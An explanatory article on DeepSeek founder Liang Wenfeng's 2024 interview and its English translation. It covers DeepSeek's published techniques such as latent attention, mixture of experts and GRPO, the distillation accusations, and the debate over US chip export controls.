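# Liang Wenfeng's 2024 DeepSeek interview, its ChinaTalk translation, and the dispute over Chinese AI innovation and chip controls

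## The July 2024 interview and its English translation

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then generate text. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer and hedge fund manager, founded it in 2023. In July 2024, Liang gave a long interview to Waves (暗涌), a publication under the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, about why Chinese AI companies lagged behind American ones. ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast on China and technology, published an English translation, *Deepseek*, that November. Two months later, DeepSeek's R1 model became world news, and reporters had few other sources for Liang's views.

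### DeepSeek's chips and the American rules

DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang co-founded it in 2015, and by the end of 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan (about 14 billion dollars), according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*. Yu Lili reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that the fund spent about 200 million yuan on a computer with 1,100 graphics processors, and two years later spent 1 billion yuan on another with about 10,000 A100s, then the best AI chip sold by the American company Nvidia. At most five companies in China had more than 10,000 such processors.

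Chips like these supply compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Inference means running the finished model for users, and companies usually charge for it by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training with more compute has generally produced better models, which is why the supply of chips became a matter of foreign policy.

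The United States began to restrict that supply in October 2022, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered chips that exceeded set limits on both processing power and the speed at which they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, which exchanged data more slowly, and sold them legally. A year later the bureau changed the rule to stop these sales. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the new rule requires a licence for a data-centre chip if its total performance score reaches 4,800, or if the score reaches 1,600 and the chip's performance per square millimetre is also high enough. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials meant the density threshold to cover the A800 and H800. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens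 Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), officials presume that they will refuse a licence for China, and the requirement also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

By mid-2024, a Chinese laboratory could not legally import Nvidia's best chips without a licence it was unlikely to get. It could still use chips it already owned, buy weaker ones, or rent strong ones from cloud companies based elsewhere. CSET pointed out the cloud rental gap at the time. High-Flyer had acquired its A100s before any of the rules existed.

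Liang was also answering an old belief that Americans go from 0 to 1, meaning that they invent, while the Chinese go from 1 to 10, turning inventions into products. The commercial argument for this was that somebody would release a better model within months, so a Chinese company could wait, copy the design and focus on applications. Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, held a similar view. According to Business Recorder, he said in 2023 that China would never recreate OpenAI's success and that Chinese firms should apply existing models commercially.

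### From the first interview to the translation

Yu interviewed Liang twice for Waves. The first interview, dated 23 May 2023, appeared as High-Flyer was setting up DeepSeek. Yu described it as Liang's first public interview in more than a decade in business. Liang talked mostly about curiosity and chips. He said researchers never stop wanting more compute, because every small experiment makes them want to run a larger one.

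A price war prompted the second interview. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model and charged 1 yuan per million tokens for it. Waves put that at a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and a seventh that of Meta's Llama 3 70B. The Chinese start-up Zhipu AI cut a price five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang told Yu that the reaction surprised him. DeepSeek had set its price by adding a small margin to its costs, and he had not expected larger companies, whose costs were higher, to sell at a loss.

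Waves published the conversation on 17 July 2024. The archive page of ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* coverage dates the translation to 27 November 2024 and credits Schneider, Angela Shen, Irene Zhang, Yiwen and Nicholas Welch. The translation was prompted by DeepSeek's recent release of R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of R1. ChinaTalk's introduction opened by reporting that the model had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests.

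### What Liang claimed

Liang said people often put Chinese AI a year or two behind American AI, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", and China would always be a follower unless that changed. He blamed habit, saying that Chinese technology companies had made money for thirty years by applying other people's inventions and had come to expect better hardware and software to fall from the sky every 18 months. He thought they lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people to produce something new. He did not think they lacked capital, and pointed to the profits of ByteDance and Tencent.

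Liang offered DeepSeek as a counterexample. He said nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas; its members were new graduates of top Chinese universities, fourth- and fifth-year doctoral students, and people a few years out of university. Anyone with an idea could use the training chips without approval. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses what a model must keep in memory about earlier text, grew out of one young researcher's personal interest, but a team then needed months to make it work.

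Liang also promised that DeepSeek would keep publishing its models. He argued that secrecy gives a company only a short lead, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up, while the know-how a team builds up stays with the company. He said publishing also attracts researchers, who like to see others follow their work. DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Liang thought it might take two, five or ten years, and until then DeepSeek would put research before products.

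All this is a founder's account of his own company, and Yu did not ask for evidence that habit caused the lag. Liang gave a different explanation when Yu asked about fundraising, and Yu did not follow up on it. Liang said that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise funds and that money had never been the problem; "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

"Never" is an overstatement, since Liang had told Yu in 2023 that venture capital firms wanted quick returns and that a company putting research first would struggle to get their money. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, says that every venture capitalist Liang first approached declined because of DeepSeek's mission. High-Flyer's profits allowed DeepSeek to manage without venture capital, but the company still could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips.

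The interview therefore offers both imitation and a shortage of chips as explanations for China's lag in AI. If the problem is imitation, a bolder laboratory can catch up using the chips it already has, but if it is chips, boldness will not be enough, because the American controls deny DeepSeek the compute it needs to build better models. Liang did not rank the two problems, but he connected them when he said that many Chinese chipmakers struggle because they have no technical community around them and work from second-hand information. On that view, the habit of imitation partly explains why China could not simply replace the chips it could no longer buy.

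### The fourfold compute estimate

Liang gave one estimate that expresses the cost of imitation in units of compute. Yu had asked where the gap between Chinese and foreign models came from. Liang answered that the best Chinese work was probably behind the best foreign work by a factor of two in model structure and training dynamics (how well a model learns as training proceeds), so that a Chinese laboratory used twice the compute for the same result. There might be another factor of two in data efficiency. A model that needs twice as much text to learn the same thing must process twice as much text, and that doubles the compute again. If the best foreign laboratory needs an amount of compute C to reach some level of ability, the Chinese laboratory needs

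2 × 2 × C = 4C.

Each chip in the Chinese laboratory therefore does a quarter as much work as a chip in the leading one. If, for illustration, the Chinese laboratory also had only a quarter as many chips, its effective compute would be one sixteenth of the leader's. If its researchers closed both efficiency gaps, that would rise to a quarter with the same chips. It would also rise to a quarter if the chip controls were lifted and the laboratory bought as many chips as the leader but kept its current methods. The laboratory would match the leader only if both changes happened.

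For a laboratory short of chips, then, better methods are worth as much as four times the hardware. Liang described the search for new model structures as a way to get more ability out of limited resources. But the search itself uses compute. He had told Yu in 2023 that copying a known model takes a few attempts, while research takes many experiments and comparisons and so more computing power. A shortage of chips therefore slows the work that might make up for it. Liang's promise to publish also limits DeepSeek's gain, because an American laboratory with more chips can adopt the same methods and regain its full hardware advantage.

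Liang's figures are rough. He gave the first factor as an estimate and the second as a possibility, and he named no models or tests. He compared the best of China with the best abroad, so the figures don't show where DeepSeek stood.

### ChinaTalk's notes and the wording

ChinaTalk's introduction added a claim that bears on both diagnoses. Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, guessed that DeepSeek had upwards of 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation after the A100. ChinaTalk gave no basis for the guess, but called this "orders of magnitude" more compute than the 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek admitted to. That overstates the difference. An H100, the standard Hopper chip, does roughly three times the work of an A100 in training, so 50,000 of them would provide about fifteen times the compute. Still, if Patel was right, DeepSeek was short of chips only by comparison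 with the largest American laboratories, and Liang's complaint should be read in that light.

The introduction also said that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions neither safety nor the stakes for humanity, only curiosity about AGI. Liang did not discuss safety in the interview either, though Yu never raised it.

In a note alongside the story of MLA, Schneider argued that advancing algorithms is fundamentally different from advancing chipmaking, where useful work requires a doctorate and years in the industry. A sharp, hungry person in their twenties can push AI forward, he wrote, and China has many of them. If he is right, the gap in originality that Liang described could close much faster than the gap in chips. The MLA story supports this only in part, since the young researcher's idea still needed a team, months of work and free use of a large computer.

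ChinaTalk's English translation is mostly close to the Chinese. A useful comparison is The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), a rival translation published on 27 January 2025, at the height of the excitement over R1.

| Chinese, with literal sense | ChinaTalk | The China Academy |
|---|---|---|
| 高端芯片被禁运 (high-end chips are under embargo) | "bans on shipments of advanced chips" | "the embargo on high-end chips" |
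| 原创和模仿之差 (the difference between original work and imitation) | "the difference between originality and imitation" | "between originality and imitation" |
| 也许我们能自己打造这样的人 (perhaps we can produce such people ourselves) | "perhaps we can train such talents ourselves" | "we aim to cultivate our own" |
| 鲶鱼 (catfish) | "catfish" | "disruptor" |

ChinaTalk and The China Academy both preserve the meaning of the sentence about originality. The sentence about chips is harder to translate. Liang's word 禁运 literally means "embargo", which suggests a total ban, but the actual rules set thresholds and required licences. ChinaTalk's "bans on shipments" keeps most of the word's force. The China Academy is more literal here but makes Liang sound bolder elsewhere. It turned his "perhaps" into an aim and used the headline "We're done following", when he had said only that Chinese AI could not remain a follower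 forever.

ChinaTalk also made small errors. It traced the catfish to a television series, but the more likely source is a Chinese business proverb about a catfish that keeps the other fish in the tank moving. It also softened Yu's description of the 0-to-1 idea from a prejudice (成见) to a "prevailing belief". A third translator, Cosmia Nebula, who translated both of Yu's interviews into English, recognized the catfish reference but mistranslated the compute estimate. The phrase "the best domestic or foreign level" loses the contrast between China and abroad on which the arithmetic depends.

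### Early reception

People in China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, according to *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). One of the first people to respond to the translation was a former guest of the podcast, who had predicted on it in October 2023 that China would lag for a while. In a comment on ChinaTalk, the former guest partly withdrew the prediction and gave a change of culture as one reason. In the commenter's view, Liang's talk of AGI and of hiring people who cared more about hard problems than about money had until then been characteristic of Silicon Valley.

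After R1 came out in January 2025, reporters returned to the interview but tended to quote only part of it. Business Recorder quoted the sentence on originality and imitation but left out the one on chips. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* quoted the sentence on chips but left out the one on originality. It translated 禁运 ("embargo") as "export control", which is the correct legal term but milder than Liang's. In China, Wu Xue (2025), in *梁文锋素描* ("A sketch of Liang Wenfeng"), used Liang's catfish metaphor in a headline. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* later concluded from leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting that Liang believes automated learning leads to general intelligence, and that hardware is a present constraint on a much longer-term ambition.

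On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang was one of nine people who spoke at a closed symposium where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the government's annual work report. The others included a gymnast, the deputy director of a hospital and a specialist in ancient books. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese policy, noted that nobody else came from a large-model company. Robin Li, who advocated applications where Liang advocated original research, had attended the equivalent meeting a year earlier. The official account does not record what Liang told the premier. ChinaTalk's *China AI Policy Updates* interpreted the invitation as political recognition that could bring state investment and government contracts, but also closer scrutiny, perhaps even a "golden share", a small state holding with special rights over a company.

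## What DeepSeek invented and what it borrowed

Liang told Yu that V2 surprised people in Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had joined their game "as an innovation contributor". In ChinaTalk's translation, he also called V2 "quite ordinary" among the innovations that appear in the United States every day. He was claiming only that DeepSeek had added something of its own to methods that others had built. Outsiders can check this claim because DeepSeek publishes its designs in detail and usually names the earlier work it builds on. All its language models are versions of the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly every large language model now uses.

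### Multi-head latent attention

A transformer produces text one token at a time, and for each new token it uses a calculation called attention to determine which earlier tokens matter. The model turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with each earlier token's key, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value it mixes into the result. Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads.

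The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them. Each new token adds to the store, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next one. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that reading from memory then becomes the bottleneck, while much of the chip's arithmetic power sits idle.

MLA stores a compressed version. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a token inside one layer. MLA multiplies h by a matrix to get a much shorter list, c, and stores only that:

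c = W₁h.

Two more matrices can turn c back into keys and values for all the heads:

k = W₂c and v = W₃c.

Training adjusts all three matrices along with the rest of the model, so that c keeps the information attention needs. Comparing a query q with the key W₂c gives the same number as comparing W₂ᵀq with c, so the model can transform the one new query instead of rebuilding all the keys from the stored lists. The usual way of marking a token's position would break this shortcut, because it rotates the token's key by an angle that depends on the position. DeepSeek therefore stores a small extra key for position, which all the heads share.

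In V2 the compressed list has 512 numbers and the position key has 64, which makes 576 per token in each layer. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the same total for V2's 60 layers, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same sizes for V3. Ordinary attention with 128 heads of size 128 would store a key and a value for every head:

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768.

MLA thus stores 1.8% as much as ordinary attention. At two bytes per number, V2 needs about 7 gigabytes to store this data for a document of 100,000 tokens. With ordinary attention it would need 393 gigabytes, roughly the memory of five H800s.

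Waves put the figure at 5 to 13% of ordinary attention and did not say which model it had in mind. With 576 stored numbers, 5% implies a comparison model with about 45 heads of that size, and 13% implies one with about 17. Both are plausible for models smaller than V2. But by 2024 many of DeepSeek's competitors had already given up ordinary attention. Google researchers had proposed sharing one set of keys and values among all the heads in 2019, and sharing them within groups of heads in 2023. Against models that use the grouped method, MLA saves much less:

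| Comparison model | Memory per token | DeepSeek's memory per token | DeepSeek's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 with ordinary attention | 3,932 KB | 69 KB (V2) | 1.8% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, grouped | 516 KB | 70 KB (V3) | 14% |
| Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, grouped | 328 KB | 70 KB (V3) | 21% |

The first row comes from the arithmetic above, and the other two use figures from Zhao and colleagues. MLA's advantage over the methods in use at the time was five- to sevenfold rather than fiftyfold.

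Sharing keys and values also reduces quality somewhat, because heads that share them can't specialise as freely. According to the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, MLA is harder to build and serve than the grouped method, but it can preserve more of the model's quality for the same saving in memory. MLA was a new solution to a problem that Google's researchers had already identified. Liang said the young researcher behind it started by summarising how attention had evolved.

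### Mixture of experts

MLA mostly makes a finished model cheaper to run. Liang's fourfold estimate was about the compute needed for training, which DeepSeek reduced mainly by using a mixture of experts (MoE).

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through all of the model's parameters. An MoE model splits the largest part of each layer into many separate blocks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the number of active parameters, those each token uses, largely determines the compute. V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active. V3 has 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active, so each token uses about one eighteenth of the model. Zhao and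 colleagues put the training compute for V3 at 250 billion operations per token, against 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

The idea of a mixture of experts (MoE) dates from 1991. Google used it for machine translation in GShard in 2020, and the French company Mistral released Mixtral, an MoE model with 13 billion active parameters, in late 2023. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) made two changes to this design.

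Dai and colleagues split each expert into several smaller ones and used proportionally more of them for each token. With 16 experts and two in use, there are 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and using eight of the resulting 64 raises that number to more than 4.4 billion with the same amount of computation, and each expert can specialise more narrowly. They also set aside a few shared experts that process every token, so that the others need not all learn the same common knowledge. They credited Rajbhandari and colleagues (2022) with the prototype of the shared expert.

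The experiments in the DeepSeekMoE paper support the design fairly clearly. A DeepSeekMoE model with 2 billion parameters matched a GShard model that had 1.5 times the expert parameters and compute. DeepSeek then trained a 16-billion-parameter version on the same 2 trillion tokens as its own dense 7-billion-parameter model, and it performed about as well with 40% of the compute. This 2.5-fold saving is larger than the twofold gap that Liang attributed to model structure and training dynamics. But it doesn't show that DeepSeek had closed that gap, because the comparison was with its own earlier model and the best foreign laboratories may already have been using mixtures of experts.

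Using only a few experts for each token saves arithmetic, but all the experts must stay in memory, and when they sit on different chips, tokens have to travel between them. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for one user over the network they described. With the much faster links in Nvidia's GB200 system, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. DeepSeek's design therefore benefits more from fast connections, and connection speed is the H800's weak point.

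V3 kept MLA and DeepSeekMoE and added a new way to spread work evenly among the experts. It also added a method of predicting several tokens at once, which drew on earlier work by Gloeckle and colleagues.

### Reinforcement learning and R1

R1 used V3's architecture, but its training was new. In September 2024, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning but did not publish the method. DeepSeek therefore knew that the approach worked but had to develop its own method.

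In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score has to be judged against an expectation, since a correct answer to an easy question teaches little. The standard algorithm, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 as proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets that expectation from a second model, usually about as large as the one in training. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which came out seven months before o1, DeepSeek dropped the second model. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the rest of the group:

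Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Aᵢ, the answer's advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. The full algorithm also limits how much the model can change in one step.

For R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. Suppose four are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to +3.9, and training reinforces it more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore used a later variant of the algorithm that discards such groups.

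GRPO saves memory and compute, but it doesn't seem to produce better reasoning than PPO. DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning.

The more striking result in *DeepSeek-R1* came from an experimental model, R1-Zero. Developers usually show a model many worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage and rewarded only correct final answers and a required format. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of either. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of edited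 examples and further rounds of training, which made the model much better at following instructions but barely changed its AIME score (79.8%).

### The verdicts on originality

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the best-known sceptical verdict in February 2025. He called DeepSeek's model probably the best work to come out of China, but said there was "no actual new scientific advance" in it, according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*. Quartz reported that he also praised "extremely good engineering". Slashdot's *DeepMind Chief Dismisses DeepSeek's AI Breakthrough as 'Known Techniques'* (2025) quoted him as saying that Google and DeepMind had invented many of the techniques. Hassabis runs a competitor, but the transformer, GShard and the earlier ways of shrinking the store of keys and values did all come from Google. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek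 R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) similarly concluded that V3's architecture was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough", and pointed to the many MoE papers of 2024.

Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI examined the same architecture in January 2025 and gave more weight to DeepSeek's changes. In *How has DeepSeek improved the Transformer architecture?*, he credited V3 with three major improvements, including MLA, and noted that it had needed much less training compute than comparable models. Erdil and Hassabis disagree less than their tone suggests, because Erdil was asking whether DeepSeek had improved a known design, while Hassabis was asking whether it had discovered a new principle.

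Other laboratories' later choices are better evidence than either opinion, because a laboratory that rebuilds its models around someone else's method suffers if the method is poor. Moonshot, another Chinese company, used MLA in its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. Mistral, whose Mixtral had preceded DeepSeek's large MoE models, adopted an architecture very close to V3's for Mistral Large 3 that December. GRPO spread further because it is easy to use with almost any model. *Reasoning Curriculum* described it as popular in October 2025, and *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* still treated it as the standard to beat in 2026.

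Liang's word "contributor" is therefore accurate. MLA, DeepSeekMoE and GRPO each improved a known design, and people outside China adopted them. None of them opened a new line of research, as the transformer and later o1 did. R1-Zero comes closest. OpenAI had already built a reasoning model, but DeepSeek published a method that others could follow, and its finding that rewards for correct answers could be enough to teach a model to reason was new to the public literature.

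### Was the team "all local"?

Liang's claim about the V2 team matters to his diagnosis because it suggests that China already had the people it needed. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the careers of the 223 people whom DeepSeek credited on five papers between January 2024 and February 2025. They found affiliations for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a public database of research publications. Of these, 111 (55%) had only had Chinese affiliations, and 49 (24%) had at some point had an American one, usually for just a year.

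Johnston and Zegart extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors in a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution. The share with purely Chinese careers hardly changed, at 145 of 271, and 80 authors had some American affiliation. Thirty-one people worked on all seven papers, including V2's, and only ten had purely Chinese careers on record. If the records are right, some of V2's core authors had studied or worked abroad, and Liang's "all local" claim was wrong.

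The records are doubtful, though. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in Roman letters, and a database can easily merge two of them. Zegart and Johnston's results include a Wenfeng Liang who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but Waves described DeepSeek's founder as having an entirely local background. The results also place some DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at a pharmaceutical company. The average author in the sample had published 61 works, which is unlikely for a staff of recent graduates. Such errors would tend to inflate the number of authors with foreign ties. The study supports the weaker claim that China trained most of DeepSeek's researchers, but it can't show whether everyone on the V2 team was local.

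### Distillation

The most serious objection to DeepSeek's originality is that it may have distilled American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The technique is common, and DeepSeek used it to make small versions of R1, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but did not publish the evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and attributed more than 150,000 of them to DeepSeek. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The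 Next Web reported.

In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek said that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of that training. It conceded that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. This somewhat weakens the result for R1-Zero. DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model had already seen a large amount of written reasoning, from which reinforcement learning could then select, and some of that reasoning may have come from OpenAI's models.

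Reuters reported in November 2026 that, in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

Distillation can't explain MLA or DeepSeekMoE. A model's answers don't reveal how it stores keys and values or how it routes tokens among experts, and OpenAI has not published those details for its leading models. Dai and colleagues trained the MoE and dense models they compared on the same text, so any answers copied from OpenAI's models would have helped both, and the 60% saving in compute must have come from the design. GRPO can't have been distilled from o1 either, because DeepSeek published it before o1 existed.

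Distillation could explain how good the finished models were. If V3 or R1 was trained partly on American models' answers, part of its ability came from compute that OpenAI or Anthropic paid for, and DeepSeek would look more efficient than it was. Nobody outside the company can say how large that part is, because DeepSeek released the models' parameters but not their training text.

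## The argument over chip controls after R1, 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. A week later its app topped the free chart in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. Nvidia lost some $600 billion in market value, a one-day record according to TechSpot. Investors reasoned that if a Chinese company could build such a model cheaply, the world would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

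That fear faded quickly. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen wrote that Nvidia's shares had mostly recovered and that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had announced nearly 50% more spending on chips and data centres than in 2024. The political debate over whether American chip controls were working, given what DeepSeek had done under them, lasted longer.

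People on both sides cited Liang's July 2024 remark that DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips. Allen treated it as an admission that the controls hurt. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quoted the same sentence but argued that V3 had shown that controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models close to the best.

Some readers also misused Liang's fourfold compute estimate as evidence about chips. Allen wrote that Liang had blamed American restrictions for making Chinese companies use two to four times the computing power, because the H800 is weaker than the H100. Lennart Heim, who studies compute at the research institute RAND, and Sihao Huang called the estimate an acknowledged fourfold "compute disadvantage". But Liang had attributed the gap to weaker methods resulting from imitation, so it would remain even if Washington lifted every restriction.

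The debate often conflated three questions: whether the controls reduce a laboratory's compute, whether that reduction affects its models, and whether it stops progress. A control constrains a laboratory if the laboratory would have more compute and could build better models without it. Models can keep improving under such a constraint, so R1's quality alone could not show whether the controls constrained DeepSeek.

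### What V3 and R1 cost

Much of the shock came from one figure. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek said that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours of H800 time, and priced it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000.

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so training would have taken 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. Pretraining, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 96% of that time.

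The figure is physically plausible. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at 250 billion operations per token. To finish in the stated time, each chip had to sustain about 390 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of an H800's peak for 16-bit numbers. Well-run clusters reach that level, and much of V3's training arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) also calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but could not confirm that DeepSeek had used them.

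Many commentators mistook the rental figure for the whole cost of developing V3. DeepSeek had said it excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excluded failed attempts, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that 50,000 Hopper chips would cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, 2,048 of them would cost $41 million, seven times the rental figure.

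The comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B exaggerates DeepSeek's lead over American laboratories in general, because Meta's model was expensive to build for its quality. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* noted that Meta had used 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek, on better-connected H100s. Most of that difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which needs about a tenth as much computation per token as Meta's dense model.

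DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published a peer-reviewed account in Nature. The details appear in the updated version of *DeepSeek-R1*:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
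| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total covers only what DeepSeek added to V3, and it excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on its older A100s. Including V3's training brings the total to about $5.9 million.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

*DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), was the main source on the company's total resources. It estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, with $1.6 billion spent on servers and another $944 million on running them. Allen's account of the estimate divides the Hopper chips into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, in addition to the 10,000 older A100s.

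The mix matters more than the total. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules. It has plenty of fast memory, which makes it good at running finished models, but RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Heim, put its computational performance at 6.7 times below the H100's. Counting an H800 as equal to an H100 in arithmetic, the Hopper chips would have provided as much as

10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 / 6.7 ≈ 24,500 H100s.

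That is less than half the headline number. Amodei had cited 50,000 H100s in interviews and later corrected himself, while Heim and Sihao Huang mentioned a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s. Either cluster would have twice the training power of SemiAnalysis's mix.

Even at the lower figure, the 20,000 stronger chips could in principle have supplied all the chip-hours for V3's final run in under six days. That would have left a great deal of compute for the experiments behind it.

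Nobody outside DeepSeek could verify SemiAnalysis's estimate of its chip fleet. The estimate relied on anonymous industry sources, DeepSeek did not confirm it, and some of the H20s may have been on order rather than installed. The 10,000 H100s are especially doubtful, because no Chinese company could buy them legally. Patel and colleagues also suggested that DeepSeek had omitted R1's compute from its paper because the number would reveal a larger fleet. The figure DeepSeek published eight months later did not support that suspicion. Training R1 and R1-Zero took 512 chips less than 12 days in total, though this figure excludes experiments.

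### The case that the controls backfired

John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that "scarcity fosters innovation". In his account, American engineers could solve problems by adding chips, while Chinese engineers had to find more efficient methods. Once China could make good chips, it would have both the chips and the methods. Villasenor added that controls reduce American companies' sales. Brookings disclosed that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were donors and said their money had not influenced the article. Those companies' interests are mixed in any case, since they compete with Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips.

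V3 offers some direct evidence for this argument. Nvidia had cut the speed of the H800's links to other chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. A common way to train a large model is to split each layer's arithmetic among several chips, which must then exchange results constantly. DeepSeek avoided this method because it works badly over slow links, and reduced the model's memory use enough to train without it.

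DeepSeek also had to spread V3's experts over 64 chips in eight machines. Sending tokens to their experts and back would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers split the work into two streams so that the chips could compute on one while sending data for the other. They also sent each token to at most four machines. With measures like these, the chips spent almost no extra time waiting for data.

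Only part of this work was a response to the controls. American laboratories also had to deal with connections between machines that were slow compared with those inside them. A mixture-of-experts model makes that problem worse, so a company worried only about slow connections would have chosen a dense model. MLA saves memory when a model answers users, which is useful on any chip. Allen pointed out that High-Flyer had been obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls existed, as high-speed traders tend to be.

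Other analysts accepted a moderate version of the argument. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET wrote that limits on computing power had probably spurred some of DeepSeek's innovations, and Carter Price and Brien Alkire of RAND said the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to optimise. Lin and Heim, also writing for RAND, objected that scarce computing power also limits experiments. They argued that if less computing power led to better ideas, small start-ups would lead the field.

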